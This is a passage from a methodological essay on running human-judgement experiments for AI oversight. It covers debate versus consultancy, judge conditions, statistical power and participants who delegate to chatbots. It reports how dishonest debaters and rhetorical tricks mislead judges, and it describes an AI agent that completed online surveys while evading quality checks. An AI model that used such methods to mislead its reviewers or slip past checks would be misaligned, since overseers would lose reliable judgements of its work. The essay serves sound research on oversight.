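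Researchers who study AI supervision can also use unusual experimental conditions that a workplace could reproduce, because companies design their own labelling and review work. If judges do better with a two-hour tutorial and a certain screen layout, the company can adopt both. Irving and Askell describe their goal as "engineering rather than science" for this reason. Most social science tries to explain how people behave in ordinary life, so any artificial condition is a problem. Alignment researchers want the most reliable judgements people can give, so they may train judges or exclude poor ones, as long as the selection does not introduce too much bias.

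The company has to reproduce every condition that affected the result, including the expensive ones, but it cannot reproduce some of them. An experimenter can pay a bonus for each correct answer because she has an answer key. The company has no key for questions that only its judges can answer, so it can pay bonuses only on test questions with known answers, mixed in with the real work. If judges recognise the test questions, they may try harder only on those.

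Such recommendations can't be applied to everyday users. A company can redesign the rating button under a chatbot's reply, but it can't make the traveller who asked about Bali sit through a tutorial or check flight times. She also cares about the answer, unlike a paid judge reading a stranger's question. Similarly, Lew and colleagues describe a study of software for tidying up files that let people work on their own folders, because they might have deleted a stranger's files without much thought. An experiment about everyday users has to reproduce their situation, ideally by letting participants ask their own questions, but it will then often lack correct answers to score their judgments against.

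Reviewers under deadline are a harder case, because the employer sets the deadline and could in principle extend it. But an AI agent does no useful work while its action awaits approval, so the employer always has a reason to keep reviews short. AISI adds that people who audit AI-written code may often be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing, which makes a short review even harder. If an experiment gives judges an hour and real reviewers get five minutes, the result doesn't show how accurately people judge under real working conditions. Testing both time limits would show how much accuracy the company loses by keeping reviews short.

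### Time, tools, pay and training

A fixed time limit gives every judge the same conditions and makes the cost predictable. But if it is tighter than in real work, as Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit may have been, it makes people look easier to mislead than they are. AISI lists as an open question whether giving judges more time to reflect helps enough to make up for collecting fewer ratings. In theory, a judge should decide quickly when a case is very easy or hopelessly hard and save her time for the cases in between, but a uniform limit prevents this. Where the budget allows, it is probably better to set a generous limit and record how long each judgement takes.

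Search access creates a similar conflict. Real fact-checkers use the web, and judges who can't use it have to rely on memory and on what sounds plausible. With open access, though, one judge may find a page that settles the question while another finds nothing, and pages change from month to month. Lew and colleagues suggest saving real content at the start of a session when live content would be too slow. A saved collection of pages would also give all judges the same evidence, but they would no longer have to decide where to look.

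Judges might also have an AI assistant, and the Google DeepMind project studied how much of its output to show them. The team built a model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On its own, the model was right 87.7% of the time. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among valid runs as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of runs agreed, and the model judged the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so using people's judgments there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

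Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the model's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help (p = .023). Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did much better when the model was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw two opposing AI arguments, similar to a one-round debate, were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from having no help.

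In the third wave, quotations no longer helped the more practised raters, and showing them everything, including the model's confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve. But quotations may never have helped as much as the second wave suggested, since one result with p = .023 among nine comparisons could easily be luck. Combining the model with raters who saw quotations later gave 91.3% overall, but the 89.3% it was compared with came from the less practised raters of the first wave. In the third wave, the model and unassisted raters together reached 90.3%. Under either explanation, researchers should test an assistant on people with about as much practice as those who will use it.

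Paying raters for accuracy had little effect. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. The bonus did not reduce overreliance on the model's verdicts, and accuracy without AI help rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not a significant change. On sentences the model got wrong, unassisted accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely significant (p = .049). A differently designed bonus had no detectable effect in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment.

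The design of this bonus may have weakened its effect. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings, but only about a 10% chance over 36. The bonus therefore depended a good deal on luck and on how many ratings someone completed. Paying for each correct answer would track effort more closely. Either kind of payment makes the study less realistic if real reviewers earn a flat wage.

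How much training and feedback to give judges also depends on what the workplace will provide. A tutorial ensures that judges understand the task, but if it also teaches them which tricks to expect, the experiment measures how well they apply the lesson. Feedback after each answer helps judges learn, but it also reveals how often the AI is wrong and makes them more skilled at the end of a session than at the start. Researchers can avoid this drift by giving feedback only during practice, before the test. If the company won't keep training its reviewers, the researcher should also test people who have had no practice.

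### Checks and exclusions

Some participants don't try at all. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to a study of online polls, sites where anyone can sign up for paid surveys attract "bogus respondents", who answer as fast as they can without being disqualified. They tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions on any topic. In an experiment that asks "Is this answer correct?", they would tend to accept every answer, which would make judges look gullible if the AI were often wrong and accurate if it were usually right. If judges instead choose between two answers shown in random order, these respondents add noise rather than bias.

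Comprehension checks catch some of these people. Jain and colleagues gave raters a short quiz with immediate feedback, and raters had to answer every question correctly to continue. This removes only people who give up, and it teaches the rest. Xu and Malkin instead let everyone continue and recorded who had failed. Among participants they suspected of using AI for written answers, 67.4% passed, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots could easily answer the comprehension question, so Xu and Malkin think these participants may have clicked through the multiple-choice parts themselves without reading.

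Stricter checks on participants give cleaner data about a narrower group of people. If a researcher keeps only the most attentive third of her recruits, her results describe attentive people, and an unselected workforce will do worse. This isn't a problem if a company that uses the results will select its reviewers by the same test. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data quality but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

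When researchers exclude judges matters as much as how strictly they do it. Suppose 100 judges read a plain debate, another 100 read one full of jargon, and all of them then take an attention check on what they read. Ten fail after the plain debate and thirty after the jargon. Dropping them leaves the 90 most attentive readers of one debate to be compared with the 70 most attentive readers of the other, so the jargon will look less harmful than it was. Researchers should therefore run checks before random assignment, or use the same check material for everyone. They should also report the results with nobody excluded.

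### Live questions or finished transcripts

A judge can question debaters during a debate or read a transcript afterwards. Transcripts hide most of the signs that someone is lying, and they let a researcher show the same debate to fifty judges. But if a judge misunderstands something in a transcript, nobody can correct them.

Irving and Askell ran into this problem in the first of their informal expert debates, which asked whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without making random choices or errors. BPP also allows random choices and occasional errors. To avoid tells, the debaters wrote out a full debate with very little input from the lay judge who was present, then showed it to several more laypeople. With so little input from her, the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding that led her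 to pick the liar.

In the next debate, about how fast a quantum computer can solve a certain kind of logic problem, one judge could interrupt throughout. She often asked for simple definitions, such as what the problem was and what a quantum computer is. Other judges then read the transcript, including her questions, and had 15 to 20 minutes to decide. They and the live judge all identified the honest debater.

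This arrangement keeps much of the benefit of each format. The live judge forces the debaters to explain themselves, and the readers' verdicts show whether hers depended on a facial expression or some other clue in the room. Irving and Askell call the safeguard "far from perfect", because hesitation in answering a question can still show in the text. A reader may also have a misunderstanding that the live judge didn't share. One success after one failure, with different questions and among colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

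AI debaters have no facial expressions to hide, so the main remaining reasons to use transcripts are control and saved time. In live sessions, every judge has a different conversation, and a protocol may appear to fail because some judges asked poor questions. That is a fair result if supervisors will question the AI in practice, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Transcripts are also quicker to judge, though a researcher who collects fifty verdicts on one debate still learns little about other debates. A researcher could have some judges question a live debater and others read the transcripts of those conversations. If the live judges did better, the likely reason would be that they could ask their own questions.

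### Judges who hand the task to an AI

An online participant may ask a chatbot for the answer, and the experiment then partly measures the chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site, to summarise a text. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is especially easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

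Newer measurements differ widely between sites. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two of them and looked for copied questions, pasted answers and admissions of AI use. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used more direct evidence, ChatGPT histories donated by workers on one high-quality site. Only 1% of 712,930 submissions involved AI help, and that share did not detectably increase over more than three years. 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The histories would not show use of other chatbots, and workers with something to hide may not have donated theirs, so the true share could be higher.

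If participants who delegate to a model score equally well under two protocols, the measured difference between the protocols shrinks in proportion to their share of the sample. A true difference of 10 points appears as 9.2 if 8% of participants delegate, and as 1.6 if 83.7% do, which very few studies could detect. People may also be more tempted to delegate judging tasks than opinion surveys, because judging tasks are difficult and have right answers, and a bonus for accuracy adds a reason to consult a model.

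Fully automated participants are a newer concern. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys and evaded standard quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks, though one of these coauthors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood's agent shows that AI can pass as a human participant, but Guntuku's figures suggest that AI help of any kind was still rare on at least one good site.

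AI use by judges is easiest to detect when it is careless. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors recognised fully AI-written answers fairly well but performed close to chance when an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Their own method, which looks for patterns across the whole survey such as unusually even answer lengths, caught 27.7% of the imitators and wrongly flagged 5% of people. If 10 of 1,000 judges were such agents, it would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 50 real people. It also needs several written answers, whereas judges often just choose an option or give a probability. Asking them to explain each judgement would supply the text, but it might make them think harder than real reviewers do.

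Preventing AI use has drawbacks too. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. A polite request not to use AI takes little effort. With one, the share of suspected users on Prolific fell from 8% to none, although with 50 people per group this could be chance. In tests in February 2026, such a request led Claude's browser agent to refuse the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's still completed 7 of 30.

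Supervised sessions give stronger protection. If one researcher can watch five people at a time by video, 400 judges need 80 sessions of 45 minutes each, or 60 hours of supervision. Some people will refuse to let a stranger watch their screen, which shrinks the sample and may change who is in it. Lew and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they know someone is observing them, so supervised judges may be more careful than they would be at work.

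Locking the browser also takes away search and other tools that real reviewers would have. Some of those reviewers will have AI tools too. A study of this group could give every judge the same AI assistant and record what each one asks it, making AI use one of the conditions being tested.

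## How many judges and how many questions: statistical power

Hiring experts, supervising sessions and excluding careless participants all leave a study with fewer judgements. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference the researcher hopes to detect.

### The calculation for two groups

Suppose that judges are right with probability *p*₁ under one protocol and *p*₂ under another, and that each judge makes a single judgement. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

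*n* ≈ 7.84[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgements. The square brackets contain the variance of a single judgement in each group. The 7.84 is 2.8 squared, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, random variation would push half of all studies below the threshold. Another 0.84 standard errors raises the share of studies above it to 80%.

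| Accuracy under the two protocols | Judgements needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,320 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times the sample. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect. If the true difference is 10 points and each group has 100 judgements, the estimated difference has a standard error of 6.7 points. An observed difference would have to be at least 13 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect.

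A study needs far fewer judges if it compares a single group with a known figure. Detecting that judges are right 70% of the time, when the model alone is known to score 60%, takes about 165 judgements instead of 706. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* compared assisted judges with the model alone in this way, and the researchers calculated that 192 participants would give 85% power to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). This design can show that a protocol works better than deferring to the model, but not which of two protocols is better.

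### Several judgements from each judge

Recruiting and training a judge takes effort, so most studies ask each one to judge several questions. The formula above then gives too small a sample, because it treats every judgement as independent. Some judges are more careful or better informed than others, so each judge's results on different questions resemble each other.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a judge's result on one question doesn't help to predict her result on another, and 1 if each judge gets everything right or everything wrong. When every judge makes *m* judgements, the variance of the group's average accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

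1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 100 judges, 20 questions each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 2,000 judgements are worth only about 690 independent ones. Asking the same people more questions helps less and less, and 100 judges with ρ = 0.1 can never be worth more than 1,000 independent judgements. If 400 judges answered five questions each, their 2,000 judgements would be worth about 1,430 independent ones, but the researcher would have to recruit and train four times as many people.

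Judges who talk to each other cause the same problem. Carro and colleagues had some of their judges discuss a debate in small groups, then calculated the net change in correct answers for each group. They randomly flipped the signs of these changes many times to see how large a total could arise by chance. This test counts a group of four people who persuade one another as one unit.

### Questions are a sample too

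A researcher who tests debate on twenty questions usually wants to know whether it helps on questions of that kind in general, so the questions are a sample from a larger set, just as the judges are. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about language research in 1973. Experimenters were testing people on a handful of words and drawing conclusions about words in general, but their statistics accounted only for differences between people, not between words.

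The same problem arises outside language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a clinical psychologist who compares two treatments for depression. She wants her result to hold for other patients and other therapists, but a trial with hundreds of patients and three therapists is weak evidence that it would hold for other therapists.

Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny worked out how such experiments behave. In a crossed design, all judges answer the same questions. Suppose that *J* judges each answer *Q* questions, half under each protocol, and that every question appears equally often under both. Their formula then amounts to

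SE² = τ_J²/*J* + τ_Q²/*Q* + 4σ²/(*JQ*)

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the protocols. τ_J is the standard deviation of the protocol's effect from one judge to another, and τ_Q is its standard deviation from one question to another. σ² is the remaining variance of a single judgement. More judges shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone.

Suppose a protocol raises accuracy by 10 points on average, but its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. It might help by 30 points on one question and do harm on another. With four questions, the standard error is at least 20/√4 = 10 points, however many judges take part, so the effect has at most a 17% chance of reaching significance. With 100 questions, the part of the error that comes from variation between questions falls to 2 points.

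A researcher who ignores this will also find effects that aren't there. If a protocol has no effect on average but the same variation between questions, it will appear to help or harm by about 10 points on any four questions. With 353 people judging under each protocol and an analysis that allows only for differences between people, the result will be "significant" about half the time instead of 5% of the time. The apparent effect would mostly reflect which four questions the researcher happened to pick.

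How many questions a study needs depends on its claim. A few are enough to show that a trick *can* mislead people, and the researcher can treat them as fixed. Estimating how much the trick misleads people in general requires a larger sample of questions. This is a limitation of studies with few questions, such as the one by Liu and colleagues with four detective stories. Repeating a study with new judges but the same questions does not help, because the results still depend on which questions happened to be chosen. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications also use new materials, often more than the original study had.

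### Why realistic questions cost power

A hidden-text question costs a few dollars to prepare, while a realistic one may take an expert several hours. The researcher therefore has to choose between more questions and more judgements on each. If differences between judges are small enough to ignore, the best number of judgements per question is

*K* = (2σ/τ_Q) × √(cost of a question ÷ cost of a judgement)

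Suppose the budget is $20,000, a judgement costs $4, accuracy is around 60%, and the effect varies between questions by 20 points as before. The table compares questions that cost $4 and $400 to prepare.

| | $4 questions | $400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per question | 5 | 50 |
| Questions | 833 | 33 |
| Total judgements | 4,167 | 1,667 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |
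| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | about 5 points | about 12 points |

The researcher would need about $128,000 to get the same precision with the expensive questions as with the cheap ones. The loss of precision is larger than you would expect from comparing the total number of judgements, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 33 questions. Fifty judgements per question is the best she can do at these prices, but it doesn't make up for having so few questions.

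The calculation assumes that the protocol has equally variable effects on both kinds of question. If its average effect were two and a half times as large on realistic questions, the expensive study would have about the same power. Nobody can know this in advance, though a pilot with varied questions would give a rough estimate of τ_Q.

### More items or more raters per item

Researchers who compare AI models face a similar choice between rating more outputs and collecting more ratings of each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by simulation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research post by two of the same researchers, explains the choice using a restaurant as an example. A thousand people who each try one meal learn about the restaurant as a whole (the forest), while twenty people who all try the same fifty meals learn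 more about the individual dishes (the trees).

The simulator generates human ratings and the outputs of two AI models, one of which is better. It then tests whether a comparison with the human ratings would reveal the difference at *p* < 0.05. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000, the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, the number of rating categories, and how unevenly the ratings fell into those categories. They based the simulations on real ratings, mostly of subjective matters. One dataset contains 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity. Another, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Other datasets covered offensive language, with raters from 21 countries, and tweets about jobs.

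One study found that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. When the score was how often a model matched the majority of raters, adding items generally helped more than adding raters. Adding raters helped more when the score compared the whole spread of opinion, which distinguishes a comment 51% of people find toxic from one that 95% do. Around 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well for the measure, but even a larger number could give unreliable results if they weren't.

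Other studies also reach different answers for different measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options, more items are better once the budget is large enough.

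Some of these simulations drew new raters for each item instead of following the same raters across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) followed the same raters and found that studies need larger budgets. For one measure, the best number of raters per item on DICES rose from 40 to 100. When separate groups of raters worked on separate batches of toxicity data, the best number rose from 9 to 20 because each batch then had its own peculiarities, which is similar to the cause of the design effect.

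These results only partly carry over to human-judgement experiments. *Forest vs Tree* scores AI models against human ratings, whereas a human-judgement experiment scores people against an answer key. Average accuracy against a key behaves more like agreement with a majority than like a spread of opinion, so the budget is usually better spent on more questions than on more judges per question, unless questions are very expensive. But some aims require many judges per question. To find out which debates mislead most people, a researcher has to estimate accuracy on each debate separately, and estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 judges per debate.

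### Debate and consultancy with 507 judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, and had each judge read about only one pair, the fewest possible. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after exclusions.

Each judge first chose between two opposite general claims about a topic. She then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic, gave her confidence, went through one of five procedures, and answered again:

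- In consultancy, she exchanged messages with the adviser.
- In ordinary debate, she read three rounds of argument, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered the same question again.
- In the second form of debate, she answered a different question on the same topic afterwards, which tested whether the lesson carried over.
- In human discussion, she read a debate, answered, and then talked it over online with other judges for 3 to 10 minutes.
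- In mixed discussion, she did the same with two language models, each of which argued for one of the statements.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage. The *p*-values are for the first change, except in the second form of debate, where the test is whether final accuracy is better than guessing. All *p*-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. The sizes of the two discussion groups are calculated from the published percentages, and the total is slightly less than 507.

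| Procedure | Judges | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | .028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 1.0 |
| Debate, then human discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | .118 |
| Debate, then mixed discussion | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 1.0 |

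Accuracy rose after all four sets of debates, which is better evidence for debate than the result from any one set. Discussion afterwards added little to accuracy, although it made people more confident.

The researchers also formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more (p = .028 for both). These are the highest final figures for voting or ordinary debate, but they are not independent confirmation, since the voters came from the debate and discussion experiments. Voting also requires three judgements per verdict. Individual judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

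### Does debate beat consultancy in these results?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They base this on two separate tests, one significant and one not, which isn't enough to show that the two protocols differ. If one protocol raised accuracy by 12 points and the other by 8, a study could easily find the first gain significant and the second not, even though the difference between the gains might be noise.

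Neither the paper's main account of the human results nor the detailed appendix on them reports a direct test of debate against consultancy, though they do report one comparing the two forms of debate. The published figures allow a rough comparison. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, and after consultancy, 39 of 80 were. The difference is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24, so the true difference could easily be zero.

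The difference in improvement favours debate more, at about 19 points (interval +2 to +36). But the debate group started 10 points lower, mainly because its judges with a wrong general belief were right 20% of the time, against 37.5% in the consultancy group. Part of the 19 points may therefore reflect a chance difference between the groups at the start.

The judges who changed their minds are more informative. In the debate group, 19 people went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If the debates had just led some people to guess again, 9 or 10 of those 23 changes should have gone from right to wrong, and a split as uneven as 4 to 19 would happen less than 2% of the time. So the debates seem to have moved people towards the truth. Consultancy changed more minds, 34 of 80, but almost equally in both directions (16 towards the truth and 18 away from it). Advisers were arguing for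 the wrong statement half the time, and people seem to have followed them.

| Answer before | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

On these figures, debate did better than consultancy because it changed correct beliefs to wrong ones less often. It corrected wrong beliefs no more often, although the numbers are small and either method could have a moderate advantage here. If both groups had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers, debate would have finished about 12 points ahead, with an interval from −1 to +26. This is suggestive evidence that debate is better, but it is much weaker than the contrast between p = .028 and p = 1.0 makes it look.

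These intervals also don't account for other ways the groups could have differed. Debate judges earned £16.93 an hour on average and consultancy judges £11.48, because the researchers adjusted pay during the study. Consultancy judges took part in a live exchange, while debate judges read a finished text. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so the exclusions could have removed different kinds of people from each group. The 100 questions also covered only ten topics. If the effect of debate has a standard deviation of 20 points across topics, the small number of topics alone produces a standard error of about 6 points.

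The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions also calls for caution. The two forms of debate differed by 0.8 points, but the interval runs from −15.0 to +13.3, so the result does not show that they perform equally well. A study would need about 420 judges in each group to show that two protocols with accuracies near 58% differ by less than 10 points.

The study of 507 people leaves so much open because its sample size was planned around a very large effect. The researchers set a minimum of 200 participants, 20 for each combination of five protocols and two beliefs, to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and the judge's general belief. With a yes-or-no outcome and a simpler design of two protocols and two beliefs, an interaction that is "medium" by the usual convention would mean that a protocol helps one group of believers by 50 points more than the other.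 To compare debate with consultancy, groups of 92 and 80 have 80% power only if the true difference is about 21 points. If the true difference is the 9 points observed at the end, a new study would need around 490 judges in each group for the same power.

### Using the same judges for both protocols

Carro and colleagues gave each judge only one debate, so that nothing she learned from it could affect how she judged another. This is a between-judge design, in which different people use different protocols. In a within-judge design, each person uses both protocols. A careful judge then raises the accuracy of both equally, so her carefulness cancels out of the comparison.

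Having every judge use both protocols can greatly reduce the number of judges needed when each answers many questions. Suppose 100 judges answer 20 questions each, with ρ = 0.1 and accuracies of 60% and 70% under the two protocols. If half of the judges use each protocol, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. If every judge answers ten questions under each, it falls to 2.0 points, provided that the protocol helps all judges about equally. The between-judge study would need more than three times as many judges to match that. When each person makes only one judgement per protocol, the gain comes mainly from recruiting half as many people.

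When each judge uses both protocols, the first can affect how they judge in the second, which is called carry-over. A judge who has just seen a debater expose a misleading quotation may read the next adviser with more suspicion. Switching the order for half of the judges removes simple practice effects, because each protocol then comes second equally often. But it doesn't remove an effect that occurs in only one order. Suppose judging a debate first raises a person's later accuracy in consultancy by 6 points, while judging a consultancy first changes nothing. Half of the consultancy results are then 6 points too high, so the study underestimates the advantage of debate by 3 points.

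A researcher can check for carry-over by comparing the protocols using only the data from each judge's first protocol. Carry-over can't affect those data, but the comparison becomes a between-judge study with half the data, which may be too small to detect the problem. It therefore makes sense to use the same judges when the protocols differ slightly, such as in argument length, and different judges when one protocol teaches a skill that would help in the other. In either design, no judge should see the same question twice.

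### Many conditions and interactions

Every added condition leaves fewer judges for the others. With 500 judges and two protocols, the smallest difference a study can detect near 50% accuracy is about 12 or 13 points. With five protocols, it rises to about 20 points.

More conditions also mean more comparisons. Five protocols form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because comparisons that share a group are not independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the sample needed to detect a difference between 60% and 70% rises from 353 to about 600 in each group.

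The Holm correction, which is less wasteful, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Liu and colleagues used it for their tests of four rhetorical tricks. The strongest individual result, for verbosity, had *p* = .052 before correction and .209 after. Their pooled test needed no correction because they had named it as the main test before collecting data.

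Detecting an interaction takes even more judges. Suppose a researcher has enough judges to detect that debate raises accuracy by 10 points, and now wants to know whether it helps experienced judges more than novices. She has to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and subtract one from the other. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and the variances add when she subtracts, so the standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, say 12.5 points for experienced judges and 7.5 for novices, it takes 16 times the sample, or about 11,300 judges instead of 706.

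In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who had been less confident beforehand gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more from debate than confident ones, depending on how the researchers divided them, but none of these differences was significant. If judges vary as much as they did in the debate group, a study would need roughly 4,000 people to detect an interaction of that size.

An interaction takes far fewer judgements to detect when the effect reverses direction. If an AI assistant raises accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 10 when it is wrong, the average effect is zero but the interaction is 20 points. About 700 independent judgements are enough to detect it, if half of them concern wrong answers. Many questions about oversight have this form, because help that makes people trust an AI more tends to have opposite effects on its right and wrong answers. A study of ordinary size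 can test for such a reversal, but it is unlikely to detect whether a protocol works slightly better for one kind of judge than for another.

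## Cost, delay, consent and model judges

Paying 4,000 judges $15 an hour for half an hour each would cost $30,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. But finding that many suitable people may take months, and by then the AI system in the study may be out of date. Judges also have a right to know what they are agreeing to, and telling them can change how they judge. Much of the evidence on debate comes from language models because they can judge within hours and don't need consent forms, but it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to people.

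### What people who run similar trials report

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, trials of AI's effect on human performance. In such a trial, researchers usually pick at random who may use an AI system, then compare how well people do a task with and without it. Studies that ask people to judge the system's outputs are different, but they have many of the same practical problems.

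The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Of the 16 experts, seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities and one at an AI company. They discussed 16 trials, six of them about biology. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of that median size, with two groups of 55 and one yes-or-no result per person, has 80% power only for a very large effect, such as a rise from 60% to about 83%.

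The experts described ten challenges and proposed nine kinds of fix. The table pairs each challenge with one of the proposals, and the last column applies that proposal to human-judgement experiments, which the interviews did not cover.

| Challenge | A proposed fix | In a human-judgement experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The trial measures present performance, but the decision concerns the future | Ask decision-makers beforehand what a result would mean to them | Carries over, since future debaters may be more persuasive |
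| Tasks cover only some of the ways people could act | Shared libraries of tasks, with several measures for each | Carries over |
| Control conditions differ from trial to trial | Agreed conventions for choosing them | Carries over, for example by always reporting the accuracy of the model alone |
| The right participants are scarce or expensive | Use the staggered release of a product as a natural experiment | The fix rarely works, because ordinary users' questions have no answer key |
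| Skill with AI varies and keeps growing | Measure it, train people, or balance the groups | Carries over |
| The AI system changes during the trial | Access to a fixed version | Saved transcripts solve it, but live sessions need the fix |
| The control group uses AI anyway | Monitoring, restricted laptops, an amnesty afterwards | Carries over to judges who consult a chatbot |
| People's expectations of AI affect the result | Analyse the logs of what they did | Easier to avoid, since both protocols can use the same AI |
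| Reports omit important details | Give sensitive details only to approved readers | Less of a problem, since few materials are secret |
| Results are hard to compare over time | Label versions and share control conditions | Carries over, and new judges can read old transcripts |

Judging studies can use saved transcripts, which stay the same even if the model changes. This is their biggest advantage over these trials. One expert had noticed a publicly available model refusing more requests than before, with no way to get the earlier version back. A researcher who studies debates can generate them all in one week and show them to judges for months, but she loses this protection if judges question the AI live.

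The amnesty is cheap and easy to copy. After the study, participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay, and the researcher can check whether the result changes when those who admit it are excluded. Paskov and colleagues warn that strong incentives mimic real-world motives but also tempt the control group to cheat.

These are all proposals from practitioners, and nobody has tested most of them against each other. Some have drawbacks. A shared library of tasks, for example, would save money and make results comparable, but it could lead a whole field to study whatever is easiest to measure.

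### Findings that age and findings that may last

Recruitment, ethics review and data collection can each take weeks or months. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, the leader on its index of AI capabilities changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader would change about five times during a nine-month study.

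Findings about how persuasive a model is, how often it is wrong and which mistakes it makes can become outdated with the next release. Human biases probably change more slowly. Wolfe and colleagues measured the low-prevalence effect in 2005, and researchers were still finding it two decades later. But one of the experts interviewed expected the same participants to perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. Judges who have seen many fluent wrong answers may come to trust fluency less.

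A researcher can keep her results useful for longer by varying features that future models will share. The finding that judges accept 40% of one model's wrong answers is of little use once developers have replaced that model. A finding that judges accept more wrong answers when nobody argues against those answers is more likely to hold for later models. Testing debaters of several strengths, as Khan and colleagues did, also helps.

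If the researcher gets ethics approval and recruits her judges before generating the final outputs, she can use a recent model without restarting the study. She still needs a short pilot with the new outputs, since a better model may no longer make the errors she planned to test.

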